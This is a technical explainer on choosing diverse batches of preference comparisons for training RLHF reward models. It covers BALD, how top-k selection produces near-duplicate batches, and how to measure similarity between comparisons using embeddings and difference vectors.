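# Choosing diverse batches of preference comparisons to label

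## What is a preference query, and why are queries chosen in batches?

Developers train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from very large collections of writing, and a later stage adjusts it with human judgments. In that later stage, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and says which is better. Developers gather thousands of these comparisons, fit a second model to them, and use that model to train the language model to give the kinds of responses people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

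Preference judgments are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which examples people label. Annotation projects usually send out many comparisons at a time, so the goal is to choose the set that would teach the model most, before any of its answers arrive.

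A preference query, or comparison, consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) instead ask people which of two robot trajectories they prefer, but most of their definitions apply to language models almost unchanged.

### From choices to rewards

The second model is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Gleave and Irving build theirs by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with a new single-output layer, and training the whole network on comparisons. Annotators choose between two responses rather than assigning rewards, so training needs a rule that connects rewards to choices.

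The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored facts about their users, still gives it as the common choice. For a prompt x with responses a and b:

P(annotator prefers a) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 2.5 for response a and 1.5 for response b. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer a to b about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102.5 and 101.5 also give 73%.

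Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices annotators made. A label has a stronger effect when the formula gave it a lower probability. The strength is one minus that probability, so in the example a vote for a pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for b pushes it down with a strength of 0.73.

Many selection methods also need embeddings to measure how similar two comparisons are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for instance, uses the values in a language model's last hidden layer at the final token (the last word or word fragment) of the prompt and response. Subtracting the second response's features from the first's gives the difference vector, ψ. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights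 w, then the reward gap is the product of w and ψ, so Biyik and colleagues can treat ψ as a full description of the information a query can provide.

### The pool-based loop

Active learning for reward models runs in rounds. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write out the general procedure, which comes to five steps:

1. Generate responses to a set of prompts and pair them up. The unlabelled comparisons form the pool.
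2. Give each comparison, or each candidate set of comparisons, an acquisition score: a number, computed with the current reward model, that says how much labelling it is worth.
3. Choose a batch of k comparisons from the pool. The simplest rule is top-k selection, which scores each comparison on its own and takes the k highest.
4. Send the batch to annotators and collect their answers.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the reward model on all of them, and go back to the first step.

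A batch in this sense is unrelated to a training minibatch, the small group of examples that a network processes in one gradient step.

Large annotation projects have run a version of this loop without scoring the queries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) sent labelers successive batches of summary pairs, sampled from whichever models seemed useful at the time, and retrained on all the labels collected so far. They report having no systematic plan for the sampling. An acquisition score is meant to replace that judgment with a criterion.

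Researchers often test scoring methods on comparisons that have already been labelled. Gleave and Irving took the comparisons labelled by Stiennon and colleagues, hid the labels, and revealed each one only when their method selected that comparison. At each step they scored 16 randomly drawn comparisons, rather than the whole pool, and kept the one with the highest score. Such a test is repeatable and needs no new labels, but the method can pick only from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving warn that this may understate what active learning can do.

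### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

An obvious acquisition score is uncertainty, which ranks comparisons by how close their predicted probability is to 50%. But this score doesn't distinguish between two very different causes of a 50% prediction.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. Annotators split eleven to eleven on one pair and voted unanimously on the other. A reward model that predicts 50% for the split pair is correct, and a twenty-third vote would change almost nothing. The same prediction for the unanimous pair means the model hasn't learned which summary annotators prefer, and a few labels would correct that.

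Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, so more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, which remains no matter how much data is collected. An acquisition score that adds the two together will spend part of the labeling budget on comparisons whose labels are mostly random.

Preference labels are very noisy. Papers on preference modelling mostly cite agreement rates between 60 and 75%. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, where random answers would agree on 50%. If all comparisons were equally hard, each labeler would have given the majority answer about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). Expertise did not help much, as the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and outside ones gave the same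 verdict on 70% of 209 response pairs, or 77% excluding ties.

At the bottom of the range, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. However, they were choosing the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%, and it is easier to agree on a choice between two.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that closer comparisons produce noisier labels.

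It is debatable whether all of this is noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, treats preference judgments as inherently subjective and objects to collapsing them into a single winner. If half the annotators consistently prefer short answers and half consistently prefer long ones, a Bradley-Terry model with a single shared reward can only rate the two as tied. A model that also took the annotator's identity as input could predict both groups' choices. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. So the aleatoric part depends on the model and on how the question is asked. Within one project, where the reward model and instructions stay the same, a selection method has to treat it as fixed.

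### BALD

The best-known score that separates the two kinds of uncertainty is BALD, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They wanted the query whose answer would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that directly means working out, for every candidate and every possible answer, what the model would look like after learning from it. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the expression so that it involves only the predictions of the current model:

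BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two responses, it is 1 bit when each has a 50% chance of being chosen, about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The averages are over all parameter settings that remain plausible given the labels so far.

Nobody can list every plausible setting of a large neural network, so practitioners train an ensemble: several reward models that fit the same labels but differ in their random starting points, and sometimes in the data they train on. Each member turns its two rewards into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. The entropy of the mean probability, minus the mean of the members' entropies, is the estimate of BALD. Four members are enough to show how it behaves:

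| Members' predictions that a wins | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same plain uncertainty, since both average to 50%. BALD scores the top row zero because every member predicts 50%. It scores the middle row more than half a bit because the members make confident predictions that contradict each other.

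Near-ties can still be useful to query. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that pairs with a small reward difference are the most ambiguous, and therefore informative. The Bradley-Terry curve gives this some support because it is steepest at a gap of 0, where an error in the estimated gap changes the predicted probability about five times as much as at a gap of 3. But this applies only while the gap is uncertain, and once the ensemble's estimates have converged on zero, another label is mostly noise.

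BALD's results depend on the quality of its ensemble, which is a weakness when the ensemble is made of language models. Gleave and Irving started every member of their ensemble from the same pretrained model. The members differed in the random initial values of the new final layer and in their training data, since each ignored a random half of the comparisons and gave the rest double weight. *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes less compute because it freezes the language model and trains only a set of small networks on its embeddings.

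Gleave and Irving tested whether their ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble's predictions were least accurate. They replaced the annotator with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of every label. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' predictions, which is closely related to BALD. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspect that members derived from the same model are too similar to disagree where their predictions are wrong. They also think that aleatoric uncertainty in preference data varies so much between comparisons that it can obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

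### Why labels come many at a time

In Houlsby and colleagues' derivation, the learner picks one query, gets the answer, updates, and then picks the next. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) point out in *BatchBALD* that this cycle becomes a bottleneck in deep learning, where retraining takes a long time. If retraining a reward model took an hour, collecting 100,000 labels one at a time would require more than eleven years of computing.

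Relying on human labelers also makes it impractical to choose queries one at a time. Kirsch and colleagues imagine hiring a medical specialist to label a single MRI scan, waiting for the model to retrain, and then hiring another specialist for the next scan. Preference labeling has the same problem on a larger scale. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, gave them paid training, and had them label a large batch of comparisons on a website. Labelers can work through a batch in parallel, but if each query had to wait for the answer to the last one, all but one of them would be idle.

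Batches therefore save time, but Biyik and colleagues note the price: the larger the batch, the staler the model that chose its later members, and the more queries it takes to reach the same accuracy. (How large batches get in commercial annotation is a separate matter, and it rules out some methods altogether.)

The loss comes from choosing all k comparisons in a batch before any of them is labeled, so no choice can use the labels of the others. Suppose the highest-scoring comparison in a pool sets a long, careful answer against a short, blunt one. If comparisons were labeled one at a time, the annotator's choice would change the reward model, and if it settled which kind of answer is preferred, the scores of similar comparisons would fall before the next pick. When choosing a batch, a selection rule can still take into account which comparisons the batch already holds, but not how annotators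 will answer them. Allowing for every possibility means averaging over 2^k combinations of answers, which is 1,024 for a batch of ten and more than 10^30 for a batch of a hundred. Top-k selection ignores both the batch's contents and the possible answers. It uses the scores from before the first pick throughout, so a near-copy of the best comparison still scores almost as high as the original.

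## Why does ranking by uncertainty fill a batch with near-duplicates?

Top-k selection picks the batch whose scores have the largest sum, so it treats a batch's value as the total of its members' values. Kirsch and colleagues write this sum as the objective of the usual method for building batches with BALD. It is the right objective only if no label in the batch makes another less informative.

The sum of BALD scores is too high when labels overlap. BALD takes the total entropy of a label and subtracts the part that comes from noise. For any one setting of the model's parameters, the annotators' answers are independent, so the noise parts add up across a batch. But the total entropy of a batch is less than the sum of its labels' entropies whenever one label helps to predict another. Kirsch and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the sum of BALD scores is never lower than the information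 in the whole batch. The excess is the overlap between labels, which the sum counts more than once.

### A worked example

Suppose four reward models are equally likely to be right. They differ on two independent questions: whether annotators prefer long answers to short ones, and whether they prefer friendly answers to formal ones. Queries 1 and 2 both set a long answer against a short one, and annotators' labels go against their true preference 10% of the time. Query 3 sets a friendly answer against a formal one, and its labels flip 15% of the time. The percentages are each model's prediction that annotators will choose the long or the friendly answer:

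| Annotators prefer | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long, friendly | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| long, formal | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| short, friendly | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| short, formal | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| **BALD score (bits)** | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.390 |

With k = 2, top-k selection takes queries 1 and 2, whose scores add up to 1.062 bits. The two queries can't provide that much information together, because both are about length, and learning which of two equally likely answers is correct provides only one bit.

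The real value of query 2 is what it adds once query 1 has its label. If the annotator chose the long answer for query 1, the two models that favor long answers now share 90% of the probability, so the prediction for query 2 rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The entropy of an 82% prediction is 0.680 bits, of which 0.469 is label noise, so query 2 adds 0.211 bits. The result is the same if the annotator chose the short answer. But query 1's label doesn't change the prediction for query 3, so query 3 still adds its full 0.390 bits.

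| Batch | Sum of scores | Information in both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries 1 and 2 | 1.062 | 0.742 |
| Queries 1 and 3 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The batch with the higher sum is about a fifth less informative. If the pool holds more copies of query 1, the gap widens with batch size, because top-k selection takes all of them before query 3. A third copy adds 0.120 bits and a fourth adds 0.060. The scores of the four copies add up to 2.124, but labeling all four gives only 0.922 bits, almost exactly as much as labeling just queries 1 and 3.

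### What a repeated query is still worth

The second copy was worth something only because the labels were noisy. If annotators never made mistakes, query 1 would settle the question about length and query 2 would add nothing. If annotators flip 10% of the labels, the copy keeps 40% of its original value, and at 17%, the rate estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, it keeps 59%.

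So a more varied batch isn't always better. If query 3's labels flipped more than about 24% of the time, it would be worth less than 0.211 bits, and repeating the question about length would be better. This arithmetic assumes annotators make mistakes independently. If a confident but wrong answer misleads everyone who reads it, a second label mostly repeats the first one's error.

### Why near-copies score high together

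Near-copies tend to sit next to each other in the ranking, which makes their overlap more harmful than if they were scattered. An acquisition score like BALD depends only on the reward models' predictions, and those predictions are usually similar for similar texts. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two comparisons with the same difference vector ψ get the same prediction from every plausible set of weights. They therefore have the same score and rank together. A label on one is as informative as a label on the other, so the second comparison is redundant.

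Queries with the same score can be different from each other. A fourth query that set a friendly answer against a formal one with 10% flips would also score 0.531 bits, and it would be an excellent choice to batch with query 1. The scores don't distinguish it from query 2, so a selection rule has to compare the queries with each other.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, met this problem when choosing pairs of robot trajectories. Small changes to a query barely changed its score, so searching the continuous space of trajectories for the best queries risked filling a batch with practically the same query. They instead chose from 500,000 sampled pairs. Top-k selection still has trouble with a fixed pool. In their illustration with 16 difference vectors on a plane, all five of its picks lie close to the center. They call this rule greedy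 selection and derive it by assuming that the answers in a batch are independent, which they acknowledge is not valid.

Their convergence proof assumes the worst case, in which only the best query in each batch teaches the model anything. With their batches of ten, the resulting guarantee requires ten times as many queries as choosing them one at a time. Real batches should do better, but proving it would take more than the independence assumption. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) warn users of *APReL*, their software library for this kind of learning, that the top few queries will be nearly identical and that one answer will make most of them redundant.

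Kirsch and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They added two slightly altered copies of every training image and selected batches of ten. BALD did worse than choosing images at random, and two other uncertainty scores did about as well as random choice. BALD's results gradually got worse as the researchers added more copies of each image.

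BALD can also fail on datasets without planted copies. On the original MNIST, its performance dropped substantially as the batch size rose from 1 to 40. On a harder collection of letters and digits, with batches of only five, it failed to beat random choice and picked too few examples of some characters. Each duplicate is probably less wasteful in preference data than in these experiments, because a second label on a noisy comparison still adds information. People rarely disagree about which digit an image shows, so a second label on almost the same image adds almost none.

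Top-k selection remains common partly because it is easy to run. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) points out that a computer can score every candidate in parallel. This is possible because no score depends on any other, which is also why the batch fills with near-duplicates. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* that a selection rule should account for how scores will change as the batch fills. They found that even adding randomness to the choice beat top-k selection with almost no extra computation, and concluded that there was no reason to use top-k in practice.

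### Ranking by disagreement in 2017

An early system for learning from human preferences with deep networks ranked its queries one by one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to choose between video clips one to two seconds long. They usually trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they planned to show, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

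*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives this variance as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ensemble that predicts a win for the first clip. By this formula, an ensemble of three can produce only two scores, 0 when the models agree and 2/9 when one differs from the other two. Every split pair therefore ties for first place, and the rule does not favor split pairs that differ from those already in the batch.

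Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation. They compared it with random queries, using 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and reported that ranking by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They didn't establish why. Near-duplicates are a plausible cause, since the clips in a batch all came from the recent behavior of one agent. The synthetic labels also followed the task's true reward without error, so repeating a query added little information. But disagreement among three networks may also be a poor estimate of uncertainty, and the comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

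In the study's Atari experiments, human labels were sometimes less useful than synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that one reason was the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of game situations. A dataset can therefore become redundant even without a scoring rule.

Drawing ten candidate pairs for every query is still common. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on preferences about several objectives, found that taking the most uncertain pairs from such a pool was only modestly better than sampling pairs uniformly.

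### Shared prompts and shared responses

Pools of language-model comparisons contain many near-copies because developers often generate several responses to a prompt and pair them in different ways. The training portion of the Reddit TL;DR dataset, which Stiennon and colleagues built from summaries of Reddit posts, has 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven comparisons per prompt. If an ensemble's members disagree about what a summary of one post should include, they are likely to disagree about many pairs of summaries of that post, so those pairs move up the ranking together.

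Comparisons that share a response are even more closely related. The reward gap between responses a and b and the gap between a and c both depend on the reward of a, so an error in that reward shifts both. Subtracting one of these gaps from the other gives the gap between b and c. K responses make K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K − 1 independent gaps. For example, nine responses make 36 comparisons but only 8 independent gaps.

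This overlap caused a problem when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adapted to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which sped up the work, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairwise comparisons. When they shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, learning the training comparisons too closely and predicting new ones less well.

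Their explanation was that each response could appear in K − 1 separate gradient updates, or eight updates for a prompt with nine responses. The reward model tended to overfit after one pass even without such repeats, so one pass over the shuffled comparisons was too much. The researchers fixed this by treating all the comparisons from a prompt as one element of a training minibatch. The model then had to process each response only once, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

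InstructGPT's labelers had already ranked the responses, so this was a failure of training rather than selection. But it shows that 36 comparisons can carry much less information than 36 independent ones. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings (9 factorial), so a ranking without ties carries at most about 18.5 bits. A rule that scored the comparisons separately could give the same set a total of up to 36 bits. The overlap cost OpenAI little because labelers produced all 36 comparisons in one task, but a project that buys comparisons separately would pay for all 36.

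Removing repeated prompts from the pool would help, but different prompts can also be near-copies of each other. For example, a template that a user fills in with different names would pass a check for exact duplicates. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's API. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and kept no more than 200 from any one user.

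### Counting the duplicates

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) measured how often BALD repeats prompts on the Reddit TL;DR data. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, started from 320 labeled comparisons, and added 320 more in each round. Only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct, so close to a hundred of the 320 comparisons in a typical batch repeated a prompt already in the batch.

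Most of BALD's repetition must come from its scores, which rank comparisons on the same prompt close together. The pool alone can't explain so much repetition. If every prompt had the same number of comparisons, a random batch of 320 would cover about 317 different prompts, or 99% of the maximum, and Melo and colleagues found few repeats in their random batches.

The researchers also print part of BALD's first batch, sorted alphabetically to group the repeats. The excerpt has 47 rows but only 17 different openings, mostly of personal posts about relationships. Ten posts appear once each, and the other seven fill 37 rows. The most frequent post fills ten rows, more comparisons than the average prompt has in the entire dataset. Melo and colleagues report that BALD sometimes chose the same prompt more than ten times. They selected the printed rows as an illustration, so the 70% figure is the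 better guide to how much repetition to expect.

BALD learned no faster than random selection on this dataset, much as Gleave and Irving had found. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundant batches and biased uncertainty estimates. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards prompt coverage.

Counting distinct prompts measures redundancy only roughly. Two comparisons on the same post may test different things, for instance if one pair of summaries differs in length and the other in accuracy. Two comparisons on unrelated posts may both test whether annotators prefer longer summaries, and then they overlap just as queries 1 and 2 do, even though the count treats them as completely different.

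## When do two comparisons count as similar?

A selection rule that avoids near-copies has to measure how similar two comparisons are. Two comparisons can share a prompt or one response and differ in the rest. Ideally, they would count as similar when a label on one helps predict the label on the other, but the obvious measures often don't meet this standard.

Suppose two comparisons share the prompt "How do vaccines work?" The first pairs a long answer with a short one, both accurate. The second pairs an accurate answer with an inaccurate one of the same length. A similarity measure based only on prompts treats these comparisons as identical, although one tests length and the other accuracy.

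Suppose one prompt asks how to pick a neighbor's lock and another asks for a forged doctor's note. In each comparison, one response refuses and the other complies. A similarity measure based on the prompts puts these comparisons far apart, but an annotator who prefers the refusal in the first will probably prefer it in the second too.

Contrasts like this recur across unrelated prompts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for consistent differences between paired responses. In votes from LMArena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, the responses differed in refusal in 16% of comparisons and in formatting, such as headings and bold text, in 45%.

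### Text overlap and prompt embeddings

The measure that takes the least compute counts shared words or phrases, and it needs no neural network. Developers mostly use it to clean datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which pooled public preference data, discarded a comparison only if its conversation history, chosen response and rejected response all matched another's. If two annotators gave the same pair opposite labels, this rule keeps both copies, which is reasonable because the disagreement is informative. An unlabeled pool has no chosen response, so an exact-match rule for it should ignore the order of the responses.

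Looser matching catches more copies but also produces false alarms. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes removing repeated math and coding problems from a training set. Phrase overlap, word overlap and embedding distance all tended to flag different problems as repeats, for instance because they shared a template. The final rule removed a problem only if its whole text appeared inside another's, and it still cut 27.2% of the math problems. The data had no preference pairs, but the same difficulty arises with any prompts that share a template, since changing the numbers can make a new question.

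Text overlap also misses paraphrases, which prompt embeddings can detect. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, first removed exact copies, then grouped prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.70 and kept one prompt from each group. (Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way.) Computing the embeddings takes one pass through a small model per prompt, or about 14,000 passes for the Reddit TL;DR data. This filtering suits a benchmark that needs varied prompts, but in a pool of comparisons it would discard one of the two vaccine questions.

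Developers can also filter the responses before pairing them. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model for images and text, describes screening candidate responses by edit distance (the number of edits needed to turn one text into another), semantic similarity and length before annotators see them. This targets comparisons whose two responses barely differ, rather than comparisons that resemble each other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public preference datasets, suggests that some labels in those datasets may be arbitrary because the two responses are so similar.

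Removing near-duplicates saves labeling budget and can also affect the learned reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that preference datasets are often unbalanced in the questions and answers they contain. If the training algorithm is sensitive to near-duplicates, anyone who adds copies, by accident or on purpose, can shift the reward it learns.

### Joined embeddings and the difference vector

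Embedding each response together with its prompt makes the similarity measure depend on the responses too. The model processes each response only once, however many comparisons it appears in. The simplest way to represent a comparison is then to concatenate its two embeddings. But much of each embedding describes the topic, so the two vaccine comparisons are still close together and the two refusal comparisons are still far apart.

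The difference vector ψ reduces this problem because subtracting one response's embedding from the other removes much of what they share. Ideally, ψ points toward length in one vaccine comparison and accuracy in the other, but toward refusal in both refusal comparisons.

Direct tests of these measures for choosing or deduplicating preference data are hard to find. In the closest one, Movva and colleagues used embeddings to predict annotators' labels. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's worked better than concatenating the two. Response embeddings alone averaged an AUC of 0.717, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the prompt gave 0.722, and adding terms for how prompt and response interact gave 0.726.

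The prompt mattered more on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the interaction terms raised the score from 0.647 to 0.674. Refusals may be part of the reason. Suppose two comparisons each pair a refusal with a response that complies, but one prompt asks for a forged doctor's note and the other for a soup recipe. Most annotators would prefer the refusal for the note and the compliant response for the recipe. A ψ built from the responses alone would wrongly treat the two comparisons as similar.

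There is also evidence that directions in ψ have a consistent meaning across prompts. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) computed ψ for 550,000 labeled comparisons, using features from existing models, and extracted the directions along which it varied most. With a small reward model's features, one direction alone picked the preferred response in 96% of test comparisons about humor, compared with 69% for a single reward trained on the same data. The 96% overstates that direction's accuracy because it is the best result among 100 directions on a test of fewer than a few hundred examples, but luck alone would not produce a result close to 96%.

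A bigger worry is that general-purpose embeddings may barely encode what annotators care about. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. If so, the accurate and inaccurate vaccine answers could have almost the same embedding, and ψ would be little more than noise.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests for a similar weakness using written opinions. It measures how often an embedding places a person's own statement closer to statements that person rated highly than to ones they rated lower. On data from 11 online deliberations, four standard embedding models did this 58 to 65% of the time. The researchers then had a language model write 875 harder cases, each with one statement that kept the person's opinion but changed the wording and another that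 kept the wording but reversed the opinion. The best model scored 48%, about the same as guessing, and the others scored 27%, 8% and 6%.

Although these cases were designed to mislead and contain opinions rather than answers to prompts, real responses can also differ by one crucial word, such as "safe" instead of "unsafe". The results also show why good label prediction doesn't guarantee useful distances. A classifier can learn to rely on the few directions that matter, while an ordinary distance weights every direction equally.

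One remedy is to keep only the relevant directions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) projects each ψ onto a small set of directions tied to preferences. Blair and colleagues learned a projection of this kind from votes on each topic, and it beat retraining the whole embedding model. But learning such a projection requires labels, which are scarce at the start of a project.

### The reward model's own features

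A reward model learns which features matter. In most designs, the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features it receives, so a ψ made from those features accounts for the entire predicted reward gap. Shen and colleagues use these features for several of their selection methods. Their reward model is a small network on top of fixed embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, and recomputing the features afterward takes little compute. If the reward model were a full-sized language model, every response in the pool would have to go through the whole network again each round.

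These features miss whatever the reward model hasn't learned yet. If its labels so far have mostly been about length, it probably represents accuracy poorly, and it may place the two vaccine comparisons close together just when a label on accuracy would improve it most. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the last-layer features being informative.

Two comparisons could also count as similar if they have similar gradients, meaning that training on either one would change the model's parameters in similar ways. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) found gradients useful for identifying helpful examples in the TL;DR data.

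With any of these vectors, measuring every TL;DR comparison against every other requires about 4.3 billion distance calculations. Biyik and colleagues first keep only the 200 highest-scoring queries, which reduces the number of calculations to 19,900.

### Swapping the responses

The order of the two responses in a comparison is arbitrary, but swapping them turns ψ into −ψ. The annotator's question stays the same, yet the Euclidean distance between ψ and −ψ is the largest possible between two vectors of that length.

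Biyik and colleagues use Euclidean distance between ψ vectors in all their methods for diversifying a batch, including the kernel of their determinantal point process. Their formulas don't correct for the order of the two options in a comparison. If that order is random, the ψ vectors of two nearly identical comparisons have an even chance of pointing in opposite directions. When they do, a method that spreads out its picks would tend to choose both comparisons.

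Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each ψ with a few active features, and ran into a related problem. When they allowed only positive feature values, the network learned many concepts twice, once for each response. Allowing negative values fixed this.

Adding the two responses' features instead of subtracting them would also remove the effect of order, but it would hide how the responses differ. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses such a sum to measure whether a feature is active anywhere in a pair. Two equally funny responses have a high total for humor, even though choosing between them doesn't show whether the annotator likes jokes.

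One fix that keeps the contrast is to replace ψ with the product ψψᵀ, a table of every entry of ψ multiplied by every other. The two minus signs cancel, so ψ and −ψ give the same table. The product also has a statistical meaning. Shen and colleagues show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison adds ψψᵀ × p(1 − p) to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. With 4,096 features the table would have almost 17 million entries, but there is no need to build it, because the distance between two tables depends only on the original vectors:

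‖aaᵀ − bbᵀ‖² = ‖a‖⁴ + ‖b‖⁴ − 2(a·b)²

The other fix is to flip the sign of ψ whenever the reward model predicts that the second response will win. Luo and colleagues set the sign from real labels, always subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one. Before labeling, a prediction has to replace the annotator's choice.

A two-dimensional example shows how the fixes differ. The first feature is length, the second is friendliness, and the current reward model gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. Query A has ψ = (3, 1), so its responses differ mostly in length. Query B has ψ = (1, 3), so its responses differ mostly in friendliness. Query C has ψ = (1, −1.9) and query D has ψ = (1, −2.1), so they are nearly identical, and each compares a longer response with a friendlier one.

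| Pair of queries | Distance between ψ | Distance between ψψᵀ | Distance after orienting ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A with responses swapped | 6.32 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.83 | 11.31 | 2.83 |
| C and D | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.47 |

Distances are comparable only within a column. Without a fix, A is more than twice as far from the version with its responses swapped as it is from B. Both fixes reduce the distance between A and its swapped version to zero, but orienting ψ pushes the near-copies C and D apart. Their predicted reward gaps are 0.05 and −0.05, so only D is flipped, and they end up further apart than A and B. Uncertainty scores are high for near-ties like these, so the product is the safer choice when such a score helps pick the batch.

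The product, however, exaggerates differences in strength. A query with ψ = (6, 2) has the same contrast as A at twice the strength, and its distance from A in the product column would be 30. Rescaling every ψ to unit norm would reduce that distance to zero, but then a slight difference in length and an extreme one would also count as the same.

### Scale, length and retraining

Feature scale distorts Euclidean distance even when the order is right. If one feature is length in words and another is friendliness on a five-point scale, a difference of 100 words outweighs any difference in friendliness. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Scale also affects any fixed cutoff for similarity. Biyik and colleagues set their cutoff as if every feature lay between 0 and 1, so if features were in the hundreds, almost every pair of queries would look unrelated.

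Response length is harder to handle because annotators may care about it. Movva and colleagues control for word count when they estimate what annotators prefer, and note that features resembling length emerge otherwise. If length dominates ψ, a comparison whose responses differ in both accuracy and length will be close to comparisons whose responses differ only in length. Removing the part of ψ that word count predicts would separate them, but it would also hide the comparisons that are about length. Keeping word count as a separate feature, with a weight that developers choose, seems a better compromise.

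Retraining also changes the distances between comparisons. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the gap between the average internal features of chosen and rejected responses grew by up to 40% after fine-tuning and preference training. This result concerns averages in language models, not individual comparisons in reward models, but a reward model's features can shift in the same way. Their scale can even change without affecting any prediction. Doubling every last-layer feature and halving the weights applied to them leaves the rewards unchanged but doubles all the distances between ψ vectors. A cutoff tuned in one round may therefore be wrong in the next, and developers who use these features need to rescale them after each retraining.

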